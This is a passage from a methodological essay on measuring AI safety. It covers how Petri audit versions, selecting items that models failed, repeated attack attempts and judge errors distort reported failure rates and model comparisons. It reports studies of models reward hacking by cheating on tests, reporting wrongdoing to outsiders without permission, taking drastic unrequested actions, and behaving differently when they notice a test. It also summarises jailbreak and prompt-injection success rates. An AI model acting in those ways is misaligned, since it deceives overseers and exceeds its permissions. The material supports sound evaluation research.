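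Adapting a test to the model can also exaggerate differences between models. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) built a benchmark of 904 scenarios and ran it on 24 models. They wrote some scenarios with Bloom's first two stages and others with Petri or by hand, and people reviewed the machine-written ones for realism and difficulty. All the models face the same scenarios, but some follow-up messages appear only if a model has shown signs of giving way, so less safe models face more pressure than safer ones.

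Even a single model may not get the same items twice. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* compared ordinary Petri with a version in which the auditor received a detailed plan for each scenario, including its files, tools and system prompt. The test ran each version five times on each of 16 scenarios about sabotaging AI safety research. In ordinary Petri, the task, the opportunity for sabotage and the amount of probing all changed from run to run, so the five runs were more like five different audits on one topic. With the plans, the files had the same layout and similar contents every time. The comparison relied on reading the transcripts, and neither version produced a clear case of sabotage, so it cannot show how much the added consistency changes a failure rate.

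Another experiment shows that the details an auditor makes up can greatly affect models' scores. Anthropic placed seven models in fictional organisations, gave them routine tasks and left evidence of wrongdoing among the files, then scored how far each model went in reporting the wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. In the original scenario, the system prompt gave the model broad freedom to act. Without that freedom, every model got its lowest score or close to it. GPT-5's score fell from about 0.25 to less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In item response terms, this one change made the item easier for all seven models. An auditor that makes up the system prompt as it goes could make a similar change by accident.

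### Comparing results across versions of Petri

Petri's instructions have also changed between releases. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 instructions, for a total of 181, and rewrote many of the old ones to make the scenarios more realistic. It also added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages and triggers a rewrite if one seems implausible. The aim was to stop models from noticing that they were in a test.

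Adding instructions can change a model's score even if its behaviour stays the same. Suppose a model shows some behaviour on 10 of the original 111 instructions and on none of the 70 new ones. Its rate falls from 9.0% to 5.5%. Anthropic advises using the scores mainly to compare models, because their absolute size depends on how many of the instructions could bring out the behaviour, which is largely arbitrary.

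Anthropic also tested the realism changes without the new instructions. It ran 10 models with two different auditors, and three judges scored every transcript. For the Claude models, the two changes together reduced signs that the model had noticed the test by a median of 47.3%. Rates of misaligned behaviour stayed broadly similar for most models, but unprompted initiative, meaning drastic actions that nobody had asked for, became less common in several. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic's researchers concluded that this was likely because the new scenarios introduced the opportunity for such an action later and surrounded it with ordinary material. Some models missed or ignored the opportunity, so they looked safer because the items had become easier to pass.

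Version 3 made deeper changes to the software. Anthropic separated the auditor from the model under test, so that users can modify each one separately, and handed the project to Meridian Labs. An add-on called Dish runs the model inside real software for coding agents. According to Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri*, the model then receives that software's own system prompt and tools, but the auditor still makes up most of the tools' results. The default settings matter too. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists a limit of 30 turns, with rollback on and the realism filter off. When Bloom runs on the same software, its defaults are 15 turns and no rollback.

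Even small updates can affect the items. According to Meridian Labs' release notes, Petri 3.0.4 stopped the auditor from changing the system prompt mid-conversation. Scores from different versions of Petri are therefore not directly comparable. To compare an old model with a new one, an evaluator should run both on the same version, with the same instructions, auditor, judge and settings. The auditor will still improvise, but it will start from the same setup for both models.

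### A large change in the items with little effect on the rate

Changing the items does not always change the failure rate. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code instead of leaving it to invent them. They tested for reward hacking, here meaning cheating to make software tests pass. In each of five scenarios, the user asked the model to fix a bug without changing the tests, but one test was impossible to pass. They ran 10 audits of each scenario in each condition, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both the auditor and the model under test.

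A judge model compared pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and chose the more realistic of the two. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the audit, so 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. The real materials raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly.

The size of the gain in realism is uncertain. Menon's *Measuring eval awareness* found that judges favour whichever transcript they see second. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, changing the order shifted the win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points. In pairwise comparisons, the same judge preferred audits 28% to 45% of the time, but when it rated transcripts one at a time, it gave every audit a lower average score than every real transcript. However, Kissane and colleagues also used single ratings and counted how often the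 model remarked that it was in a test, and both showed an improvement.

The result for reward hacking is uncertain as well. With 50 audits in each condition and a rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about ±20 percentage points, and probably wider because there were only five scenarios. When Kissane and colleagues repeated the test on Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for reward hacking, the rate rose slightly in the more realistic audits, again with a large margin of error. They also instructed the auditor to try different wording if the model behaved well, which could have hidden a difference between the conditions.

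Still, it makes sense that this change had less effect than the one that reduced unprompted initiative in Petri 2.0. The rewritten Petri scenarios made the opportunity to misbehave easier to overlook, while the coding audits gave the model the same impossible test in more realistic surroundings.

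## How choosing items that models have failed changes the rate

A generator can write far more items than anyone wants to run, so evaluators often keep only some of them. One common method is to run a single model, the reference model, on every item and keep the items it fails, because a random sample can miss rare failures. If a model misbehaves on one item in 10,000, for example, a random suite of 1,000 items will probably contain no failures, and evaluators will learn only that failures are rare. A suite of past failures is smaller and makes it easier to see whether a new model has improved. But a model's failure rate on that suite no longer represents its failure rate on all the items the generator writes.

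### A worked example

Suppose a generator writes a pool of 1,000 items, half of them easy and half hard. The reference model fails 10% of the easy items and 60% of the hard ones. A new, safer model fails 5% and 40%. Over the whole pool, the reference model's failure rate is 35% and the new model's is 22.5%.

The team runs the reference model once, keeps the items it fails, and then runs both models on those. These are the expected numbers:

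| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items in the pool | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Items the reference model fails, which the team keeps | 50 | 300 | 350 |
| Kept items the reference model fails when run again | 5 | 180 | 185 |
| Kept items the new model fails | 2.5 | 120 | 122.5 |

The reference model now fails 52.9% of the items and the new model fails 35%. Both rates are about 1.5 times as high as in the pool, because six sevenths of the kept items are hard.

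The reference model also does much better on the second run than on the first. It failed all 350 kept items on the first run, because only items it failed were kept, and 185 on the second. Some items got in because they are hard and others because the model happened to slip, and most of those slips do not happen again. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If the team retrains the reference model and its failure rate on these items falls from 100% to 52.9%, the retraining has not helped, because the rate fell that far without it. The figure to compare with the new model's 35% is 52.9%, which the team can get only by running the reference model again.

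The team could try to remove the luck by keeping only items that the reference model fails twice in a row. That leaves 5 easy items and 180 hard ones. The reference model would fail 58.6% of these on a third run, and the new model would fail 39.1%. Luck now has less effect on which items are kept, but the suite is even harder, so both rates are further from those in the pool.

A short formula covers all of these cases. Let fᵢ be the reference model's chance of failing item i, and gᵢ another model's chance. If the team keeps the reference model's failures from one run, the other model's expected failure rate on them is

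ḡ + Cov(f, g)/f̄

The bars mark averages over the pool. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the two models tend to fail the same items. For the new model it is 0.04375, so the rate rises from 22.5% to 0.225 + 0.04375/0.35 = 0.35, or 35%. If the two models' failure chances were uncorrelated across items, the covariance would be zero and the new model's rate would stay at 22.5%. For the reference model itself, g is the same as f, so the covariance equals the variance of its own failure chances.

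### Why the reference model is at a disadvantage

In this example, the same items are hard for both models, but real models also have weaknesses of their own. Suppose half the pool uses role-play and the other half uses false claims of authority. Model A fails 60% of the role-play items and 20% of the authority items, and model B does the reverse, so each fails 40% of the pool. If the team keeps only the items that A failed, three quarters of them are role-play items. On a fresh run, A fails 50% of the kept items and B fails 30%. If the team had kept B's failures instead, B would look worse by the same amount.

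Running A again does not help here, because A's failures on role-play aren't due to chance. Keeping equal numbers of failures from A and B helps, because each model then fails 40% of the suite. Using a third model to choose items avoids favouring A or B by design, though its weaknesses may still resemble one model's more than the other's.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models with nearly equal overall results can still fail different items, so selection can raise one model's failure rate more than another's. This could not happen if the Rasch model were exactly right, because two models with the same θ would have the same chance of failing any given item, and selection would raise both rates equally.

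Researchers ran into this problem well before they began generating safety tests. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial NLI*, tested whether models can tell if one statement follows from another, using examples people had written that fooled a particular language model. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found that collecting data this way lowers scores in general, but disproportionately for the targeted model. When they filtered existing test sets instead, the models' ranking could depend heavily on which model they used as the filter.

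OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, gives a recent example. OpenAI assembled a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's training to refuse. Attacker models wrote the prompts, with instructions to break earlier GPT models. Two of those earlier models, GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol, refused less often than Astra did, which OpenAI says is expected because the prompts were designed to jailbreak earlier models.

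Some of Astra's lead therefore probably comes from the choice of prompts. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, which helps show that Astra did not simply learn to resist familiar attacks. But the older models were still at a disadvantage, because that attacker was also aimed at past models.

### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

OpenAI also selects items by past failure in its main tests for disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Its models had come close to the maximum score on an earlier set, the Standard evaluations, so it introduced a harder one called the Production Benchmarks. OpenAI built these conversations to represent challenging examples from real use, focusing on cases that its existing models were not yet handling ideally. It warns in the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) that the error rates do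 not represent average traffic, and repeats the warning in the cards for GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

OpenAI has changed the tests over time. In the May and July cards, it merges harassment and hate into one category and renames the violence category "gore". In September, it replaced the measure "not unsafe", which covered a model's output, with a "safe completion rate", which also covers its actions. Two cards from October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), still have a section for challenging prompts. OpenAI reruns older models for each comparison. It cautions that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare scores from different cards directly.

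Every extremism score in the May and July cards is a multiple of 1/53, so the extremism set probably has 53 conversations. GPT-5.5 Thinking's score of 0.925 would then mean four failures, while the three models before it had perfect scores. The July scores for gore fit a set of 65 conversations, but the May scores do not. OpenAI may have changed the gore set between the two cards, or graded a different number of responses.

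For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI published an estimate for ordinary traffic alongside the benchmark scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains the method, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation. OpenAI took a uniform random sample of past text conversations between GPT-5.5 and ChatGPT users who allow their data to be used for improving models. It removed the last reply from each, had Sol write a new one, and used an automatic grader to look for violations. For sexual content, the two methods gave very different results:

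| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on the Production Benchmarks | 5.6% | 5.2% |
| Simulated failure rate in ordinary traffic | 0.05% | 0.07% |

Sol's rate on the benchmark is more than 70 times its rate in the simulation. Sol also looks slightly safer than GPT-5.5 on the benchmark but less safe in the simulation. Neither difference is strong evidence by itself, because the benchmark scores are only 0.4 points apart and OpenAI tested the simulated changes at the 10% level without correcting for the number of categories.

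The simulation also shows why OpenAI needs a harder set. It predicts that Sol will violate the harassment policy in about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns, so a random sample of 10,000 turns would contain about one violation.

Simulated rates also have errors. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own past traffic and compared the simulated rates with the real ones, the typical error was a factor of 1.2. In an earlier study of GPT-5.4, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), the simulation got the direction of change right 92% of the time for categories whose real rates had changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

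Outside evaluators usually can't repeat this because the conversations are private. OpenAI therefore tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but not to compare two similar models.

Even a perfect correction for selection would leave other differences between a test's rate and the rate in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared agents' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for substantially raised or lowered its success rate, depending on whether the stated purpose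 was correct.

OpenAI makes a rough correction for selection in one of its bias tests. The test measures whether a model's replies contain harmful stereotypes that depend on whether the user's name is typically male or female. OpenAI chose more than 600 prompts on which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, had shown high rates of bias. It considers them about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divides each model's score by 10. GPT-5.5 Instant's published score of 0.0101 therefore corresponds to about 0.10 on the chosen prompts.

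Dividing every score by 10 may bring the scores closer to the rates in ordinary use, but it doesn't make comparisons more accurate, because the ratio between any two models stays the same as on the selected prompts. The right divisor can also differ between models. In the role-play example, it would be 1.25 for model A and 0.75 for model B.

### Generators that search for failures

Some generators search for failures while they are writing the test. AutoBencher, a method for building capability benchmarks, treats test writing as an optimisation problem. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to check whether models follow the behaviour guidelines that AI companies publish. An outer loop explores broad themes that a guideline covers, and an inner loop turns each theme into specific prompts. For a guideline about being optimistic but realistic, one scenario was a student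 who had failed an exam and wanted encouragement. A candidate model answers each prompt, a judge model rates the answer from 1 to 5, and the ratings guide the next round. Ahmed and colleagues used a five-point scale because most answers would have passed a simple pass-or-fail test, leaving the search with little information to guide it.

They then chose 20 prompts for each guideline, spread evenly across the judge's scores, so that the final set would draw out both good and bad responses. This selects less strongly than keeping only failures, but it can still greatly change the mix of prompts. Suppose a search produces 200 prompts, of which 160 get the best score and 10 get each of the other four. Taking four prompts at each score keeps 2.5% of the prompts that the candidate handled best and 40% of the rest.

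At this stage, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the prompts, answered them and judged the answers for OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's guidelines. Ahmed and colleagues then ran 16 models on the resulting 2,360 prompts. In their main comparison, they tested each company's model on that company's guidelines and used the same model to judge the answers. Anthropic's model followed its guidelines 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. GPT-4.1 was the only one of the three tested on prompts chosen partly for its own weak answers. This may account for some of the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic, though the guidelines and judges also differed.

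A search is also harder to correct for than a filter. A filter starts from a fixed pool, and anyone who has the pool can still test models on all of it. In a search, the prompts in each round depend on how the candidate did in the previous round, so a different candidate would have led to different prompts.

A search or a filter can use the failures of many models instead of one. This makes the suite less dependent on any one model's particular weaknesses, but more items get in by chance. If each of ten models has a 2% chance of failing an easy item, there is an 18% chance that at least one of them will, so keeping every item that some model failed keeps many items that most models nearly always pass.

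### Reweighting to the original pool

A team can correct for the selection if it gives every item some chance of being kept and records that chance. Suppose the team in the worked example keeps all 350 items that the reference model failed and a random tenth of the 650 it passed. The suite then has 415 items. Each of the 65 passed items represents ten in the pool, so it gets a weight of 10, while each failed item gets a weight of 1.

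The new model should fail 122.5 of the 350 items and 10.25 of the 65. Counting each failure among the 65 ten times gives 122.5 + 10 × 10.25 = 225 failures, or 22.5% of 1,000, which matches the model's rate in the pool. The same calculation for a fresh run of the reference model gives 185 + 10 × 16.5 = 350, or 35%. This weighting would also restore the tie between models A and B, because it does not require the models to have the same weaknesses.

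The resulting estimate is less precise because it depends heavily on the 65 passed items. The 95% margin of error for the new model's failure rate is about ±6 percentage points, compared with ±4 for 415 items drawn at random from the generator. Keeping more of the passed items would reduce the margin.

If the team discards every item that the reference model passed, it loses a lot of information about the new model. The new model would have failed about 102 of those 650 items, nearly half of all its failures in the pool. A team that knows only the size of the pool can set limits on the new model's failure rate by assuming that it passes all the missing items or fails all of them. This gives a range of 12% to 77%, too wide to be of much use.

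The team can estimate the failure rate better by weighting each kept item by one divided by its chance of being kept, which is the chance that the reference model failed it. Each kept easy item had a 10% chance, so it counts as 10 items, and each kept hard item had a 60% chance, so it counts as 1.67. The 350 kept items then count as the original 1,000, with the right mix of easy and hard. To estimate these chances, the team has to run the reference model many times on every kept item and exclude the run that put the item in the suite. Items that the reference model never fails had no chance of being kept, so weighting cannot account for them, even if the new model fails them often.

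Ahmed and colleagues stored every prompt their search produced, along with its score, so an analyst could reweight their 20 prompts per guideline to match the full set. The reweighted rate would still describe only prompts from a search aimed at GPT-4.1. Estimating a rate for ordinary use would require a sample of ordinary conversations, like the one OpenAI drew for its simulation.

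## How the number of attempts and the judge change the rate

Two teams can run the same items on the same model and report different failure rates because one gives the model a single attempt at each item and the other gives it fifty, or because they use different judges. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates do not support the conclusions people draw from them, and they set out conditions under which a comparison is sound. *Red Teaming*, a 2024 forerunner of the paper, advised in general against comparing the rates across time, settings or systems.

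### What a failure rate estimates

The argument rests on the difference between an estimand, which is the exact quantity someone wants to know, and an estimate, which is a number that approximates it from data. In a medical trial, the estimand might be the share of all eligible patients who would survive three years on a new treatment, and the estimate is the share of trial patients who did. If researchers compared that estimate with two-year survival on the old treatment, nobody would accept the result, however many patients took part.

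Chouldechova and colleagues therefore set two conditions. Conceptual coherence means the two estimands are comparable, so that a difference between them would support the conclusion. Measurement validity means each reported rate accurately measures its estimand. A confidence interval doesn't show that either condition is met, because it covers only sampling error.

A threat model with three parts, written (s, D, C), specifies the estimand. The success criterion s correctly labels any response 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is not. The goal distribution D is the population of harmful requests, with the probability of each. The conditions C cover the attacker's knowledge and resources. An evaluator also needs a rule for turning several attempts at one request into a single success or failure.

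Evaluators cannot observe s or D directly, so they use the judge in place of s and the suite's prompts in place of D. If a generator writes the prompts, the population of prompts it produces may differ from D, which is one reason a measured rate can differ from the quantity it is meant to estimate.

### Repeated attempts

Researchers report "attack success rate" as the share of harmful requests that an attack got the model to fulfil, not the share of attacks that succeeded. They allow very different numbers of attempts at each request.

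Suppose a model has a chance p of failing an item on one attempt, and the attempts are independent. It passes one attempt with probability 1 − p and all K attempts with probability (1 − p)^K. Its chance of failing at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K

If a model has a probability p = 0.01 of responding unsafely to an item on each attempt, and the test makes K = 392 independent attempts, the probability of at least one unsafe response is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98. When one unsafe response is enough to fail the item, a model that handles it safely 99 times out of 100 will almost certainly count as having failed it.

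In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested two attack methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, a model from Meta, and reported success rates of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for an established one. Their method drew 392 responses to each request, and a scoring model picked the one most likely to count as a success. For the established method, they drew one response per request. The new method may have been better, but these two rates can't show it. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test. The established method builds 500 candidate prompts for each request as it runs, so the researchers could have tried 392 of those and counted the request as a success if any of them worked.

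Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how far repetition could go without any attack method. Another team had compared 17 methods on 160 requests, with about 50 attempts at each request. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the best method had a success rate of 0.88, compared with 0.31 for sending each plain request once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request 50 times, at a setting that makes responses very random, and reached 0.83. They used a different judge, so 0.83 and 0.88 are not strictly comparable, but most of the other methods had scored below 0.6. Llama 2 is a very old model, and these figures don't show how current models would behave, but repetition raises the rate in the same way for any model that sometimes fails.

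Repeated attempts could also explain why the two teams found failure rates of 10% and 40%. A model with a 10% chance of failing each item on one attempt has a 41% chance of failing it at least once in five attempts. When failures are rare, K attempts multiply the odds of failure by about K, which raises an item's difficulty in the Rasch model by about ln K. Ten attempts add about 2.3 units, more than the 1.8 units needed to explain the teams' results.

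### Why a single-attempt rate cannot be converted

It might seem that an evaluator could put a single-attempt rate into the formula and get the rate for five attempts. This works only if every item has the same chance of failure. Here are three invented models that all fail 10% of the time on a single attempt:

| Attempts per item | 10% chance on every item | 20% chance on half the items, none on the rest | Certain failure on a tenth of the items, none on the rest |
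|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% | 10% |
| 50 | 99% | 50% | 10% |

Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's responses are. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the single-attempt rate stayed around 0.2 at all but the highest temperatures, while the rate over 49 attempts rose with temperature. At low temperatures, the model responds in nearly the same way each time, so its results resemble the last column of the table. At higher temperatures, it failed many requests less often, but it had a small chance of failing more of the requests that it never failed at low temperatures, and those chances add up over 49 attempts.

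Results for a newer model show how much this matters. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each scenario, and Anthropic published both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios with at least one success. With extended thinking on and no added safeguards, the results for Opus 5 were:

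| Setting | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |

The shares of attempts are nearly equal, but the shares of scenarios are 33% and 7%. In the second setting, all of the roughly 15 successes came from one scenario. If every scenario had the same 0.54% chance of success per attempt, we would expect at least one success in about nine of the 14. Counting attempts can also rank configurations differently from counting scenarios. In the same graphical interface tests, the older Opus 4.8 failed more attempts with thinking on (7.1%, against 6.2% with it off) but fewer scenarios (seven, against nine). With only 14 scenarios, the gap of two could easily be chance.

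The ranking of attack methods can also change with the number of attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two methods on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. One method had the lower success rate with a single attempt but the higher rate with 15.

Feng and colleagues also offer a way to predict the rate for many attempts from a smaller number. They assume that the chances of failure across items follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of items with no failures after N attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^−c, where c is small if many items have a chance of failure close to zero. Suppose 40% of items have no failures after 100 attempts. If c is 0.4, about 16% will still have none after 1,000 attempts, but if c is 1, only 4% will. Estimating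 c requires the number of failures on each item, not just the average. Using 100 attempts per item, they predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler baseline. The method assumes that every item would eventually produce a failure, which may be wrong for items that a model always refuses.

Some comparisons are valid even when the number of attempts differs. On another of Anthropic's prompt injection tests, a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, while 15 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time. Extra attempts cannot lower a success rate, so Opus 5 would also have had the lower rate with equal attempts.

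### Errors by the judge

Now suppose each model gets one attempt per item, and let α be its true failure rate, the share of its responses that are unsafe under the success criterion s. A judge makes two kinds of mistake. It flags only some of the unsafe responses, a share called the true positive rate (TPR), and it wrongly flags some of the safe ones, a share called the false positive rate (FPR). Unsafe responses therefore add TPR·α to the reported failure rate, and safe responses add FPR·(1 − α):

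expected rate = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true rate of 0.5. The judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, but the expected measured rate is 0.46 for one system and 0.60 for the other. These figures imply that, out of 100 responses from the first system, the judge flags 38 of the 50 unsafe ones and 8 of the 50 safe ones. For the second, it flags 45 and 15. It makes 20 mistakes on each system, but most are missed failures on the first and false alarms on the second.

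If the judge has the same TPR and FPR for every model, and TPR is higher than FPR, the models' expected rates are still in the correct order. But the differences between them shrink, which matters most for very safe models. Suppose a judge catches 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. A model with a true rate of 1% has an expected rate of 2.9%, and a model with a true rate of 0.1% has an expected rate of 2.1%. The first model's true rate is ten times the second's, but its expected rate is only about 1.4 times as high, because most of the flagged responses are false alarms.

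Rearranging the formula gives FPR + (TPR − FPR)·α. However safe a model is, its expected rate cannot fall below FPR, and however unsafe it is, the rate cannot rise above TPR. Richer item response models have similar limits. The three-parameter model's allowance for lucky guesses is a floor under the chance of passing, and a four-parameter model adds a ceiling. With an imperfect judge, the chance that a response goes into the matrix as safe is

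(1 − TPR) + (TPR − FPR)·σ(a(θ − b))

so the floor is 1 − TPR and the ceiling is 1 − FPR. In item response models, however, the floor and ceiling belong to the item and apply to every model that takes it. They can account for an ambiguous item that the judge gets wrong equally often for all models. They cannot account for a judge that treats models differently. In the example with two systems, the ceiling is 0.84 for one and 0.70 for the other, and an analysis with a single ceiling would wrongly give the systems different values of θ.

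Judges can make more mistakes on one model's responses than on another's. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often misclassified one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same study, with a rule-based judge, an attack's measured success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a judge that used ChatGPT, the rates were 64% and 36%, reversing the order.

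*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judge models with 6,642 human labels of responses from four open models. In a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would be right half the time, one judge correctly labelled 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain harmful requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. These figures understate judges' accuracy in ordinary use, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged, which left out most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. But the flagged responses are the ones counted in a failure rate. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because on some kinds of request nearly all of them agreed and were consistently wrong.

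False alarms also build up over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, a model that gives 392 safe responses to an item has a 98% chance of at least one flag. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that relied on sampling many responses had the highest reported success rate. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of flagged responses that people confirmed as harmful. This correction is rough because it ignores harmful responses that the judge missed. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

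A team that knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

α = (reported rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

This gives 0.30/0.60 = 0.5 for both systems in the example. To estimate TPR and FPR, people have to label a sample of flagged and unflagged responses from each model. If the judge gives a score, as Bloom's does, they have to estimate both rates at the threshold the team used, because moving the threshold changes them.

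### Prompts that ask for nothing harmful

A perfect judge and an equal number of attempts help little if the items do not test what the evaluator thinks they test. In the study of 17 attack methods, the 160 requests covered 16 categories of behaviour that AI companies' policies restrict. Between 31% and 52% of the plain requests "succeeded" on the first attempt, depending on the model, and the rate was above 80% in some categories.

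Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that answering many of them would not violate the companies' policies on any reasonable reading. One request in the adult content category asked for tips on using dating apps, and another asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. They also checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with one would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly fine. Many of the requests asked whether the model could do something, such as write campaign emails, without giving the details it would need, so a model that answers "yes, what is the campaign about?" has not yet done anything wrong.

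An item response model would not identify these as bad items. Most models answer a harmless question about dating apps, so if the judge counts an answer as a failure, the item gets a high difficulty, b, just as a very effective attack would. Its discrimination, a, will be close to zero if otherwise safe models answer it as readily as the rest, which might reveal the problem. But if the safest models in the group are also the ones that refuse too much, a could look normal, so someone has to read the items to find the bad ones.

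Bad items also distort comparisons between categories. A higher failure rate for political activities than for violent crime may only mean that the political requests were milder. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. If both sets of requests were samples of what real users ask, the rates could be compared, because they would show how often the model misbehaves in each category in ordinary use.

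### A shared budget

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way to equalise the number of attempts. Every attack method gets the same maximum number of calls to the model under test for each request. Every response counts as one call, including refusals, blocked responses and those a method uses to prepare its attack. The same judge scores every method's responses, and testing on a request stops when the judge first flags a response. The paper reports the success rate at every number of calls up to the maximum.

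They ran 11 methods this way on five models, with up to 100 calls per request. On Llama 3.1 8B, one method led another by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls but trailed it by 91.5% to 96.0% after 100. By average rank, another method placed last of eight with one call, third with five and sixth with 100. A shared budget therefore makes a comparison fair at that budget, but the ranking may change at other budgets.

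The budget also does not equalize all the resources that methods use. Many methods use a second language model to write prompts, and He and colleagues count calls to that model separately. To reach a 60% success rate on Llama 3.1 8B, one method needed a single call to the model under test and about 17 to the prompt-writing model, while another needed 13 calls to the model under test and about seven to the prompt-writing model. The budget does not cover the length of the responses, the price of the calls or the work of people who write prompts by hand, and the protocol does not yet include conversations with several turns. Replacing one method's prompt-writing model with a different model of similar size raised its average success rate from 27.7% to 49.0%.

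Using the same judge for every method does not equalise its errors, because different methods produce different kinds of response. *A Coin Flip for Safety* warns against stopping at the first flag. A method that uses more of its budget gives the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. The confidence intervals reported by He and colleagues cover variation in the sample of requests, but not variation between judges or between runs.

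### Why the response matrix is not enough

Suppose a team enters a 0 in the response matrix whenever a model failed an item at least once in K attempts. An analyst can still fit an item response model if K is the same for every model, though the items will come out harder. But if K differs between models, the difference will change their estimated safety, θ. When failures are rare, a model that had ten attempts at each item will look about 2.3 units less safe than an equally safe model that had one. The analyst can't tell this from a real difference in safety using the matrix alone.

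The analyst cannot undo the damage by working backwards from the zeros. After 392 attempts, an item with a 1% chance of failure and an item with a 50% chance will both almost certainly have a 0. If the team kept the result of each attempt, the analyst can calculate the rate for any smaller number of attempts. When n independent attempts at an item include f failures, the chance that K of them, picked at random, include at least one failure is

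1 − C(n − f, K)/C(n, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K attempts from n. With two failures in 50 attempts, the chance for K = 10 is 36%. If each attempt builds on the last, as in many automated attacks, picking at random makes no sense, and the analyst has to use the first K attempts in order.

Correcting for the judge requires the full text of the responses, not just the final verdicts, so that the team can run a better judge on every response or have people label a sample to estimate TPR and FPR for each model. Chouldechova and colleagues say that corrections after the fact are often infeasible without very detailed logs, and they had to run new experiments because the existing data was not enough for their own analysis. Even a complete log is not enough if testing stopped at the first flagged response and that flag was a false alarm, because nobody knows whether the model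 would have failed on a later attempt.

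## Estimating item difficulty and model ability on safety benchmarks

Once a team has fixed the number of attempts and chosen a judge, it can fill in a response matrix and estimate a, b and θ from it. Calibration means estimating the items' difficulties and discriminations from the responses of many models, called the reference panel. In 2026, Spagliardi and colleagues calibrated six existing safety benchmarks with panels of 29 to 82 models, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated eight with up to 192 models.

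### Calibration step by step

Calibration starts with model responses. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran each model once on up to 5,255 items at temperature zero and scored the responses with each benchmark's own judge. Spagliardi and colleagues took most of their data from public results and ran only two multiple-choice benchmarks themselves, which cost about $100 for 29 models. Where a judge had graded responses on a scale, they counted a response as safe only if it got the top grade. A more lenient cut-off would have made every item easier.

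The team then drops the items that every model passed or every model failed. If every model passed an item, a difficulty of −10 fits the responses well, but −100 fits them even better, so there is no best estimate. Dropping these items and the unanswered ones left Fonseca Rivera and colleagues with 5,067 items. A model's failure rate on the remaining items can differ from its rate on the whole benchmark. If a model fails 40 of 1,000 items, and 200 of the others are dropped because every model in the panel passed them, its failure rate rises from 4% to 5%.

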